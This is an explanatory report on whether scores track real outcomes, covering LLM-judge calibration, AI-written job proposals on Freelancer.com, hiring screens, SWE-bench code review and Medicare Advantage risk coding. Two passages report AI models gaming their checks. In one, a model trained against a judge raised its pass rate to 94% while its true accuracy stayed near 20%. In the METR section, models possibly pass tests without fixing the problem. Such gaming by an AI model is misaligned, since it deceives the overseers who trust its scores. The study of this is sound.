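Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts, each answered by five set-ups of AI models. In 50 repetitions, the 95% intervals based on raw marks never contained the true value, while theirs did about 95% of the time. The improvement in ranking the set-ups was much smaller. Raw marks put 91% of pairs in the right order, and calibrated marks with the adjustment for length put 94% in the right order. The calibration passed the test for three set-ups but failed for one that was deliberately unhelpful, whose answers scored 0.31 lower than predicted on a scale from 0 to 1. The outcomes treated as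 true were marks from a stronger AI model, so the experiment supports the statistics but doesn't show how well the method predicts what users want.

The same test works for the training provider. At the first quarter's success rates, 60% above the threshold and 27% below it, the later quarter would have had 83 successes. It had 70. Given the uncertainty in both quarters, a shortfall of 13 could easily be chance. But there were 18 fewer successes than predicted above the threshold, which is harder to attribute to chance, and about five more below it, so the two errors partly cancelled out. Landesberg and Narayan suggest guarding against this by also checking the error within each tenth of the scores.

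If the judge only accepts or rejects, an organisation can correct its pass rate using its error rates:

share truly right = (pass rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The true positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. Before training in Zhou's maths experiment, the judge accepted 96% of right answers, 65% of wrong ones and 72% of all answers. With unrounded figures, the formula gives 21%, which matches the true share of right answers.

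This correction can fail badly if the error rates are out of date. After the model trained against the judge, the pass rate was 94%. With the old error rates, the formula puts the share of correct results at 93%, but the true figure was still about 20%. Training had raised the false positive rate to over 90%, a change that could only have been detected by checking new outcomes.

Even with fresh outcomes, small errors in estimating the judge's error rates matter when the judge accepts many wrong answers. If the company had estimated the original false positive rate as 67% instead of 65%, its answer would have been 16% instead of 21%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by estimating all the rates together and keeping the judge's error rates within ranges that are plausible given the checked cases. This cut the average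 squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% in a version that treats cases separately according to the judge's confidence. The improvement was largest when there were few true outcomes, but the method can introduce some bias if the ranges are wrong.

Neither kind of correction is always better. In Landesberg and Narayan's comparison, calibrating the marks gave intervals about nine times narrower than the accept-or-reject formula did. But when the checked sample had a different share of successes from the cases being assessed, calibration was off by as much as 14 points, while the formula stayed close to the truth. A company that reuses last quarter's checked sample runs this risk whenever the success rate changes, so it should draw a new random sample each quarter.

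## What comparisons with outcomes have found

Data from Freelancer.com, covering the years before and after the release of ChatGPT, provide some of the clearest evidence that a score can stop predicting outcomes. Employers post short jobs on the site, and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. The site records whom each employer hires and how the employer rates the finished work.

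### Proposals before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used an LLM to score how well proposals fitted the job, covering all those sent before ChatGPT's release and about 39% of those sent after. The LLM rated each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five asked whether the worker had engaged with this particular job, for example by reading the details of the post, and these counted double. The other four covered skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no points for engaging with the job. The total ran from 0 to 18. In a small check, the LLM's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

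The researchers calculated these scores afterwards, so employers never saw them and workers were not trying to raise them. Workers were still trying to please employers, though, who wanted much the same things that the scores measured.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for fit with the job improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as a price cut of about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. This estimate adjusts for the worker's reputation, country and speed in applying, and covers only applications that the employer probably read.

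The score also predicted job outcomes, though weakly. Among hired workers, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. The score alone explained about 1.3% of the variation, a correlation of roughly 0.11. Range restriction probably lowered the correlation, because only the hired applicant has an outcome and the average job attracted 29 applicants.

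Most of the score's value seems to have come from the effort behind the proposal. Workers took an average of about a minute and a half to read a post and apply. A worker's proposals usually scored higher when the worker spent longer on them, and workers who spent longer were more likely to earn five stars. Allowing for time spent reduced the score's own contribution by 41%.

The table compares the period before ChatGPT with jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

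| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as one standard deviation of score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut worth as much as one extra point | About $9 | About $3 |
| Change in the chance of five stars for each extra point | +1.7 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in the chance of five stars when time spent doubles | +3.5 points | +3.2 points |

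Effort still predicted good work in 2024, but the score was no longer a reliable sign of effort. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool had an average score of 11.9, and among these, the ones that took longer to write scored lower.

The later results cover only 1,659 hires, but the 95% interval for the effect of an extra point, about −0.5 to +0.5 percentage points, rules out a link as strong as the old one. Range restriction probably doesn't explain the loss either. Employers gave proposals less weight in 2024, so they selected less strictly on them, which should have made any remaining link easier to see.

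The average number of applicants per job also rose from 29 to 63, and the share of applications from people with no previous job on the site rose from 13% to 21%. But the timing supports AI writing as the main cause. Before ChatGPT, a score three points higher went with a 30% to 40% better chance of getting the job. This advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the site launched its own tool in April 2023. These figures cover only whom employers hired and don't measure how well the work went.

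### Who would get hired without informative proposals

The records do not include each applicant's ability, so they cannot show whether employers began to hire weaker people. Galdin and Silbert estimated this with a model of the market before ChatGPT. In the model, able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal, and employers use proposals to judge ability. They then removed the proposals, leaving employers with only prices and visible facts such as reputation.

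In this simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5% and the share of jobs filled by 1.5%. Able workers lost out partly because they tended to have higher costs, which made it harder to compete on price. Reputation and other visible facts did little to help them, since these explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability.

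These figures depend on the model's assumptions. The model estimates ability, which nobody measured directly, from workers' prices and the time they spent on proposals. The simulation also makes proposals completely uninformative, while real employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. It doesn't let employers add new checks either, such as hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest, which Galdin suggests in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* The 19% is best read as an estimate of how much able workers had gained from informative proposals, and the real loss since ChatGPT could be smaller.

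### Callbacks and cover letters

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the site's writing tool, which produces a proposal with one click. Only members on the more expensive plans could use it, and employers could not tell who had. The study covers 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months in 2023. The researchers measured how closely each proposal was tailored to the job post by the overlap in wording, giving distinctive words more weight.

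Using the tool raised this measure by an estimated 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written the least tailored proposals gained the most, so the differences between workers narrowed. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that employers start with applicants) fell by 52%, and the correlation between tailoring and job offers became negative.

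The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened within the first month, especially among experienced employers. It also weakened for proposals that workers had written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell them from proposals written with it. Meanwhile, the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. Employers trusted tailoring less once workers could produce it more easily, as Frankel and Kartik's model recommends.

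Callbacks reflect employers' decisions, not performance, so the fall shows only that employers lost confidence in tailored proposals. The five-star ratings suggest that they were right to do so, at least for coding jobs.

Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages. Tailoring could still have lost its value, because employers may have compensated by relying on reputation, and the proposals were only weak predictors to begin with. Even so, the result gives reason for caution about the simulated harm, although eight months may be too short for the full effects to appear.

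Editing the AI's draft seems to have helped workers get offers. One standard deviation more editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. But in Galdin and Silbert's data, AI-assisted proposals that took longer got lower fit scores. The two studies cover different jobs and periods, but together they suggest that software ranking proposals by fit could penalise the editing that employers value.

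In *Labor market signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues report two field experiments with job seekers and recruiters. LLMs improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages, to which recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned who had used an LLM, they placed more value on good letters written by people. An automated scorer that weighted every passage equally would probably have rewarded the improvements to standard passages.

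### Predicting who stays in a job

Studies of AI hiring tools often lack data on what happens after people start work. *Better Together* (2025), a study in which AI interviewed job candidates, has no data on retention or productivity, but it does report whether candidates had a new job five months later, according to LinkedIn. Of those who passed the AI interview, 23% had a new job, compared with 21% of those who failed it. The figure was 41% among shortlisted candidates, but being shortlisted itself helps someone get a job. A new job anywhere is also weak evidence of how well a person would have done in the one they applied for.

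*Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) uses an outcome from the job itself, whether new hires stay longer than 90 days. The data come from a Mexican hiring platform that asks people how far they agree with 42 statements about traits such as diligence and emotional control. Before an employer starts to use the scores, its new hires answer the questions and the employer records whether they stay past 90 days. The study covers 8,119 workers at a consumer goods company (A), a coffee chain (B) and a retail chain (C).

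The researchers could not get the platform's own models, so they built one for each company from its workers' answers. The table shows how well each model distinguished workers who stayed from those who left, measured by the AUROC (0.5 is no better than chance).

| Model built for | Tested at A | Tested at B | Tested at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Company B | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
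| Company C | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

Each model predicted well at its own company and failed at the other two, probably because the same answers mean different things in different jobs. For example, employees with higher emotional control tended to stay at the retail chain but leave the coffee chain. Gaming cannot explain the failures, because these people already had their jobs and the scores weren't used to make decisions about them. The companies had also hired them without using the scores, so selection by score had not narrowed the range of scores. An employer therefore needs its own outcome data, even if the vendor has good results from another company.

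The high values on the table's diagonal would be more convincing if the researchers had tested the models on people hired later. A simple model that adds up weighted answers achieved only 0.53 to 0.58, so nearly all the predictive power came from complicated combinations of answers. These combinations may be real patterns, but the researchers tested each model on randomly chosen records from the same dataset, and a flexible model can do well on such a test by matching near-duplicate questionnaires, if the dataset contains any.

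The rankings were also rather unstable. When the researchers built two models from separate halves of one company's data, the models' rankings of later applicants correlated at only 0.38 to 0.45. An applicant's rank would therefore depend considerably on which past workers' data were used to train the model.

It is also unknown whether the scores still predict retention once jobs depend on them. Applicants can easily claim to find instructions simple to follow, even if they don't. The platform collected 172,242 applications after the three companies adopted its screening, but the researchers had no retention outcomes for them.

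### A good judge that makes poor choices

Comparisons are easier to run for AI outputs, because a researcher can collect several answers to the same question and check them all. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used 5,000 questions that people had asked chatbots, with four answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the dataset.

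The correlation was 0.47, which many developers would consider good enough. But when Landesberg used the judge to pick the best of the four answers, it succeeded only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved. If random answers were worth 0.70 on average and the best answers 0.80, the judge's choices would average about 0.72.

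The difference arises because some questions get good answers from almost every system and others get poor ones. The judge can tell these questions apart, which raises the overall correlation but does not help it choose between answers to the same question. About 74% of the variation in the judge's scores was between questions, as was 81% of the variation in the reference scores. The overall correlation is then

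r(between) × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r(within) × √(0.26 × 0.19)

where r(between) is the correlation between the average scores for each question, and r(within) is the correlation for answers to the same question after subtracting those averages. Landesberg found that r(within) was 0.27, so the second term is only 0.06. The other 0.41 of the 0.47 comes from differences between questions, which are useless for choosing an answer.

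The same thing could happen in hiring. If a company scores applicants for both engineering and sales jobs, and engineers get higher scores and, later, higher performance ratings, the overall correlation between scores and ratings may be high even if the scores don't predict which of two engineers will perform better. The company should calculate the correlation separately for each job.

Ties made the judge's choices worse. It used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same question tied. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge directly which answer was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. The judge could apparently detect many differences that its scores did not reflect. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.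 Landesberg also found that direct comparison did not always help with four answers to choose from.

The answers were fixed before the judge saw them, so nobody had optimised them against its scores. The judge was still a poor measure for this decision, though it might be useful for comparing the average quality of two AI systems over thousands of questions. The study used reference scores rather than outcomes in use, so it cannot show how much users would have gained from better choices.

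### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests can check whether code produces the right results, but a project's maintainers also care whether a change is readable and fits the rest of the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgments on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

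The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections reflected differences in judgement or the artificial conditions of the review. METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Roughly half the changes that passed the tests would not have met the maintainers' standard. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, so nearly a third of it came from the maintainers' strictness toward all changes, including good ones.

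Some changes were rejected only for poor style. Others passed the tests but failed to solve the reported problem or broke something else. Failing the tests was more informative than passing them. Maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution to only one problem.

The comparison puts the AI models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, whereas the human changes had already been through review and revision. METR expects that better instructions and feedback could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so the gap may be larger or smaller for current models. Test scores appeared to be improving faster than acceptance rates, by about 10 percentage points a year, but the evidence for this was weak. The difference was smaller and no longer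 statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

Research results are harder to check with automated tests, so expert judgement matters more. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on questions from two unpublished papers, whose authors rejected both of the agents' results. Two cases are too few to estimate a rejection rate.

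### Telling gaming, selection and a poor measure apart

A weak correlation between scores and outcomes can mean that the score never measured the right thing, that people have learned to game it, or that the organisation sees outcomes only for high scorers. A poor measure needs replacing, and gaming calls for evidence requirements and audits. If the organisation lacks outcomes for low scorers, it may need only better data.

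An organisation can separate these causes by measuring the correlation under three conditions. The table shows the expected results if only one cause were present.

| Cause | Nothing depends on the score, all outcomes known | People gain from a high score, all outcomes known | People gain from a high score, outcomes known only for high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor measure | Weak | Weak | Weak |
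| Gaming | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Selection | Strong | Strong | Weak |

Many employers have data only for the last column, where all three causes look alike. To fill in the first column, an employer can score new hires it chose without using the score, as the Mexican companies did. To fill in the second, it can hire a random sample of applicants who believed their scores would count. It should collect both sets of data over the same period, because otherwise a change in the job could look like gaming.

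The Mexican models failed at other companies under the conditions in the first column, so neither gaming nor selection by the score caused the failure. They did well under the same conditions at their own companies, but nobody has yet published results for the other two columns. The LLM judge also did poorly when nobody was gaming it and every answer's reference score was available, which suggests that it is a poor measure.

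The Freelancer.com data on completed jobs belong in the last column, since only the winning applicant has an outcome. Gaming is still the most likely explanation, because the link between score and outcome disappeared after writing tools arrived, when employers were selecting less strictly on proposals. The workers need not have been dishonest, since accepting a fluent AI draft raises the score without the effort that a high score used to indicate.

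A stronger study would give a writing tool to a random half of applicants and hire some people from each half by lottery, without telling managers which of them had used it. If scores predicted performance only among people without the tool, the tool would be the reason they failed to predict it in the other half. On Freelancer.com, access to the writing tool depended on which membership people paid for, and everyone could use ChatGPT, so the comparison is less clear.

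METR's results are harder to classify. The tests did not measure readability, so they were an incomplete measure of acceptable code. But developers may also have trained their models on similar tests, which could have taught the models to pass without fully solving the problem. A second, hidden set of tests for the same behaviour would help distinguish these explanations. If changes passed the usual tests but failed the hidden ones, that would suggest gaming or gaps in the usual tests. Poor style in changes that passed both sets would show what tests of behaviour leave out.

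Gaming and range restriction often combine to lower the correlation between scores and outcomes. Suppose the correlation is 0.50 when nothing depends on the score and 0.35 when applicants have a reason to game it. If the employer hires only the top-scoring fifth, the correlation among those hired is about 0.17. Correcting for range restriction raises the estimate to 0.35 but not to 0.50, because it doesn't remove the effect of gaming. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.50 and 0.35, the employer would need outcomes for about 470 people with a reason to game the score and another 470 without one.

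## A full case: the Medicare Advantage risk score

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. About 35 million of them use Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide coverage and the government pays a fixed amount per member. The others use traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, the payment for each member depends on a *risk score*, which predicts how much that member's care will cost. Insurers must be able to support the diagnoses behind the score, auditors check samples of those diagnoses, and a public commission compares the payments with what traditional Medicare would have spent.

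The risk score comes from a published statistical formula, not a language model. AI is used only in the steps around the formula. Insurers use AI to search medical records for diagnoses, and the government plans to use it to help auditors check those diagnoses.

### From diagnoses to a payment

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, fits the formula to data on people in traditional Medicare. The current version relates their 2018 diagnoses to their 2019 spending. Each age group and each category of illness has a coefficient that reflects the extra spending associated with it. A person's raw score is the sum of the coefficients that apply to them, and a final score of 1 means average expected spending.

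*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), an explainer from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the example of Mr Smith, who is 73 and has diabetes and heart failure. His insurer receives $12,000 a year for an average person. The table shows his score with these two illnesses alone, and then with morbid obesity added after the insurer searches his records.

| | Two illnesses | Obesity added |
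|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70 to 74 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with complications | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Having both illnesses | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Morbid obesity | – | 0.186 |
| Raw score | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Final score | 0.912 | 1.076 |
| Payment for the year | $10,943 | $12,911 |

(KFF prints 0.336 for heart failure, but its total of 1.034 requires 0.360.)

The final score is

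raw score / 1.067 × 0.941

Dividing by 1.067 keeps the average score at 1 in years after those covered by the formula's data. Multiplying by 0.941 lowers the score by 5.9%, the minimum cut that Congress requires because insurers record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does.

The extra diagnosis raises the insurer's payment by $1,968 a year, or 18%, even if the insurer spends nothing more on Mr Smith. Some diagnoses raise it much more. Adding heart failure to the record of a man who has only diabetes also adds the coefficient for having both, and raises the payment by about $5,000. Doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to record every diagnosis, because they need only those that support the service they are billing for.

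### How true diagnoses inflate the score

Even if Mr Smith really is obese, the payment can be too high, because the formula is estimated from data in which many true diagnoses are missing.

Suppose 20 people in every 100 have a condition that adds $3,000 a year to their costs, but only 10 of them have the diagnosis recorded in traditional Medicare's data. The other 10 raise the average cost of the 90 people without the diagnosis by $333. The formula therefore adds $2,667 for the diagnosis, the difference between the two amounts. An insurer with 100 similar members that finds and reports all 20 cases receives $26,670 more than if it had reported 10, although its members are no sicker and cost no more to treat. An audit would find nothing wrong, because every diagnosis is true.

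The tendency to record more diagnoses for the same people is called *coding intensity*. It varies a lot between insurers, so the 5.9% cut corrects it badly. An insurer that codes as traditional Medicare does gets scores 5.9% too low, while one that codes 20% more intensively still has scores about 13% too high after the cut. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the annual report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, found that eight insurers were above that 20% level in 2024 and that 16% of members were in plans that coded less intensively than the cut corrects for. CMS could make the cut larger but never has.

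### What counts as evidence

A diagnosis counts only if a medical record supports it. Patil and Graham (2026), in *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding*, describe three ways in which insurers obtain diagnoses:

- A doctor or hospital records them when treating the member.
- A clinician finds them in a *health risk assessment*, often a home or video visit by a contractor that the insurer hires. Oversight bodies estimate that home assessments add $7.5 billion a year to payments.
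- The insurer, a contractor or AI software finds them in a *chart review*, a later search of the member's medical records.

A treating doctor's note is usually stronger evidence than a health risk assessment or a chart review, because the insurer starts and pays for both of those. All three can turn up real illnesses, but a record shows only that somebody documented the condition. Insurers can report a condition from a health risk assessment even if nobody treats it that year.

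KFF found that chart reviews raise payments for one member in six. A 2019 study by the health department's Inspector General, cited by Patil and Graham, found that insurers almost always used the reviews to add diagnoses rather than delete them. Adding missed diagnoses without deleting wrong ones raises the average score, even if every addition is correct.

AI makes these searches cheaper. Suppose one chart in 50 yields a new diagnosis worth $1,968, or about $39 per chart searched. An insurer that searched everyone's records would lose money using human reviewers at $50 per chart but make money using software at $5 per chart, even if the search included members whose doctors had no reason to mention the condition.

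CMS has now restricted *unlinked* chart reviews, which don't connect a diagnosis to a particular visit or other service as *linked* reviews do. The Inspector General estimated that unlinked reviews led to $2.7 billion in potential overpayments in 2017. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), published on 6 April, excludes diagnoses from unlinked reviews from risk scores starting in 2027, except for people who switch insurers. CMS expects the change to lower payments by 1.53%, compared with 1.78% without the exception.

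The effect could be smaller. KFF found that only a third of the diagnoses insurers added through chart reviews in 2022 came from unlinked reviews, and insurers may respond by linking more of them to visits. CMS also expects the underlying trend to raise risk scores by 2.50% in 2027, which would more than offset the reduction. A bill in Congress, the No UPCODE Act, would go further and exclude all diagnoses that come from chart reviews and health risk assessments. According to Patil and Graham, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would save $124 billion over ten years.

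### The federal audits

In Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audits, CMS selects some of an insurer's members and asks for medical records that support their diagnoses. The insurer has five months to send them and may submit at most two records for each condition, because a single valid record is enough. These details come from *CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of a January 2026 CMS memo. CMS still plans to buy AI tools to support the people who check the records, but says that "human certified medical coders" will make any decision that could lead to a repayment.

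Until recently CMS audited only a small share of its contracts with insurers. In May 2025 it announced that it would audit every eligible contract for every year, and the law firm Mintz (2025) reports that CMS aimed to finish the audits for 2020 to 2024 by early 2026. Under the January memo, new rounds would instead start about every three months, beginning in February 2026. Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026) reports that by late November CMS had begun audits for every year from 2018 to 2024 except 2022 but had published no findings. CMS expected to issue the first findings, for 2018 and 2019, by the end of the year, so an insurer that inflated its scores in 2018 would have kept the money for about eight years.

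Even when audits cover every contract, they check only a small share of members. Each contract's sample ranges from 35 to 200 members, depending mostly on the size of the contract. The audits for 2019 cover about 550 contracts, according to Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results*. Even at 200 members per contract, they would check 110,000 people, about 0.3% of the number now enrolled.

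For the 2020 audits, CMS also chooses only from members whom at least one of two predictive models places in the top quarter for likely overpayment, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026). For 2018 and 2019, it used the top tenth. The error rate among these members will probably overstate the rate among all members.

The Inspector General runs separate audits. In September, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported that two of these audits, one of a Humana plan and one of a UnitedHealthcare plan, found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years. Two plans are too few to show how common the problem is across the programme.

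### From a sample to a whole contract

How much an insurer could lose depends mainly on *extrapolation*, which means applying the error found in the sample to everyone the sample represents. Suppose the predictive models flag 10,000 members of a contract, and the insurer was overpaid an average of $500 for each, or $5 million in total. CMS audits 200 of them at random. The insurer repays about $100,000 without extrapolation and about $5 million with it.

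A 2% chance of having to return an overpayment, with no further penalty, falls far short of the deterrence condition. Even full extrapolation only recovers the overpayment. Any further penalty has to come from elsewhere, such as lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage Under Continued Scrutiny* reports that the Justice Department is stepping up these cases, and some allege that insurers reviewed charts only to add diagnoses.

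Small samples make extrapolation imprecise. If overpayments in the example have a standard deviation of $1,500 per person, a sample of 200 gives a 95% interval of $2.9 million to $7.1 million for the total overpayment. With a sample of 35, the interval runs from almost nothing to about $10 million.

Insurers mainly object to the standard of proof. Traditional Medicare's data also contain unsupported diagnoses, which affect the formula. Suppose 20 people have a diagnosis in those data, but four of the diagnoses are wrong. If each true case adds $3,000 in costs, the formula values the diagnosis at only $2,400, because it averages the cost of 16 true cases over 20 people. An insurer that also has 20 diagnoses, four of them wrong, receives 20 × $2,400 = $48,000, which is what its 16 true cases cost. If auditors then take back the money for the four wrong diagnoses, the insurer is left with $38,400,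 which is $9,600 less than those cases cost.

The proposed remedy is a *fee-for-service adjuster*, which would let insurers keep payments up to the level of error in traditional Medicare and repay only the excess. CMS said in 2012 that it would apply one, but in November 2018 it proposed not to, partly because its own study had indicated that errors in traditional Medicare's data do not cause systematic payment errors in Medicare Advantage. AHIP (2019), the insurers' trade association, defended the adjuster, arguing that insurers are audited against a standard of error-free records while the payment formula is based on data with errors.

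AHIP's logic is sound but incomplete, because traditional Medicare's data have missing diagnoses as well as wrong ones. Missing diagnoses lead to overpayment when an insurer reports more completely, as in the earlier example. An adjuster that accounted only for wrong diagnoses would correct the error that costs insurers money and leave the overpayment in place.

In 2023 CMS adopted a rule that allowed extrapolation for payments from 2018 onwards, with no adjuster. Humana sued, and on 25 September 2025 a federal court in Texas vacated the rule on procedural grounds. The court found that the government had not given proper notice of the final version and opportunity to comment on it (Crowell & Moring, *CMS Appeals Humana v. Becerra*, 2025). The judge also noted that insurers had relied on CMS's "nearly thirteen-year-old position" (Mondaq, *Court Vacates CMS's 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits*).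 The government appealed that November, and its lawyers filed a reply brief in June 2026 (Shumate, Pulham and Shaw, *Reply Brief for Appellants*, 2026).

CMS is trying again through a new rule. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to “CRUSH” Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026) describes a proposal, published on 19 November 2026, that would let CMS extrapolate for payments from 2018 onwards, again without an adjuster. According to Legal 500, it would also allow extrapolation from smaller samples of particular groups of members. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Until there is a final rule or a ruling on appeal, insurers will not know whether the current audits will require them to repay only the errors found in a sample or a sum many times larger.

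### Comparing payments with traditional Medicare

Checking every diagnosis would not tell auditors whether the scores predict costs correctly. MedPAC examines this by estimating what Medicare Advantage members would have cost in traditional Medicare. For 2026, it projects that the government will pay insurers $615 billion, which is $76 billion (14%) more than those members would have cost.

| Source of the difference | Billions of dollars |
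|---|---|
| Members who cost less than their scores predict | 57 |
| Higher coding intensity, after the 5.9% cut | 22 |
| Everything else | −3 |
| Total | 76 |

The largest item is *favourable selection*, which occurs when members cost less than other people with the same score. People often describe it as insurers attracting healthier members, but the score already allows for recorded illness. Suppose two people both have a score of 1, but one would cost $8,000 a year, perhaps because they dislike going to the doctor, and the other $16,000. The formula predicts $12,000 for each, which is right on average. If only the first joins Medicare Advantage, the government overpays by $4,000, even though every diagnosis is correct and complete.

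Nobody can observe what a Medicare Advantage member would have cost in traditional Medicare, so researchers start with people who switch from traditional Medicare to Medicare Advantage. They compare what these people spent before the switch with what their risk scores predicted. Switchers tend to have spent considerably less than predicted.

To estimate the effect of coding, MedPAC assumes that members of both programmes are about equally ill once it has allowed for age, sex, low income and living in an institution. It then attributes the remaining difference in scores to coding. This method overstates the effect of coding if Medicare Advantage members are sicker than assumed, and understates it if they are healthier.

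MedPAC projects that scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than they would be in traditional Medicare, or about 4% higher after the cut. KFF reports a lower estimate from CMS staff, who calculated that coding would have raised 2022 scores by 1.5% to 2.0% after the cut under the current formula.

The two estimates are for different years, and coding intensity tends to grow. An increase of only about half a percentage point a year would be enough to get from the CMS figure to MedPAC's. But CMS used MedPAC's method and so shares its assumption about illness, which means the two estimates don't independently confirm each other. The choice between them also has a modest effect on the total overpayment, which would fall from $76 billion to about $65 billion if coding added only 2% in 2026.

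### The insurers' case

The insurers' strongest argument is that MedPAC estimates selection from traditional Medicare's data alone, without records of the care that Medicare Advantage members receive. The consultancy FTI makes this objection in a report that two insurers' associations supported. Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) replies that the Medicare Advantage records are too incomplete to use, and that MedPAC has since dealt with several of FTI's other points, for instance by including people with kidney failure. Its two authors are not neutral, since one is a former vice chair of MedPAC and FTI's report also criticises their research.

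A study by the data company Inovalon, also supported by AHIP, compared 10,287 people who joined Medicare Advantage at about 65 with 35,243 similar people in traditional Medicare. Contrary to MedPAC, it found that insurers attract costlier members and reduce spending. It covers a group that MedPAC's approach handles poorly, since people who join at 65 have no earlier Medicare spending to examine. But it leaves out everyone who joined later or qualified through disability. Another Inovalon study, of people who joined when they first became eligible, found even more favourable selection than MedPAC does.

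Even if the insurers were entirely right and selection added nothing, MedPAC's other figures would still leave an overpayment of $19 billion. But selection accounts for three-quarters of the total, so better data on members' care could change the estimate a great deal.

Insurers also argue that the comparison ignores what members get for the money. In 2026 plans receive an average of $2,660 per member to pay for extras such as dental care and lower charges. MedPAC agrees that these benefits matter to members and says that its estimate does not measure insurers' profits. Whether the benefits justify the cost is a separate question from how much more the government pays. In September 2026 MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended the analysis at an insurers' event (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*).

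### Changing the formula or auditing the diagnoses

Between 2024 and 2026 CMS phased in a revised formula, V28. It removed or narrowed several conditions that insurers recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. Vascular disease, for example, had been one of the most common additions from unlinked chart reviews, and many vascular diagnoses no longer affect payment. The Kenyan experiment's robust rule similarly gave less weight to the habits that people could change most easily.

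MedPAC estimates that V28 reduced coding intensity by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years. Insurers partly offset these reductions. Coding intensity was about 14% in 2024, so two more cuts of 2.9 points would bring it to about 8% in 2026, but MedPAC projects 10%.

MedPAC's estimate of the total overpayment also fell, from 20% for 2025 to 14% for 2026. The two main reasons were V28 and newer data showing that scores had been rising more slowly than MedPAC had assumed. Because of the newer data, part of the fall is a correction to the earlier estimate.

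The estimates for the main remedies are hard to compare directly, but they give some idea of scale.

| Remedy | Estimated effect | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% cut | Lowers every score by 5.9% | Differences between insurers |
| V28 | Lowered coding intensity by 2.9 points a year for three years | Extra coding of the remaining conditions |
| Excluding unlinked chart reviews | Lowers payments by 1.53% in 2027 | Linked reviews and health risk assessments |
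| Proposed audit rule | Recovers about $9 billion for each payment year | True diagnoses that traditional Medicare tends to miss |

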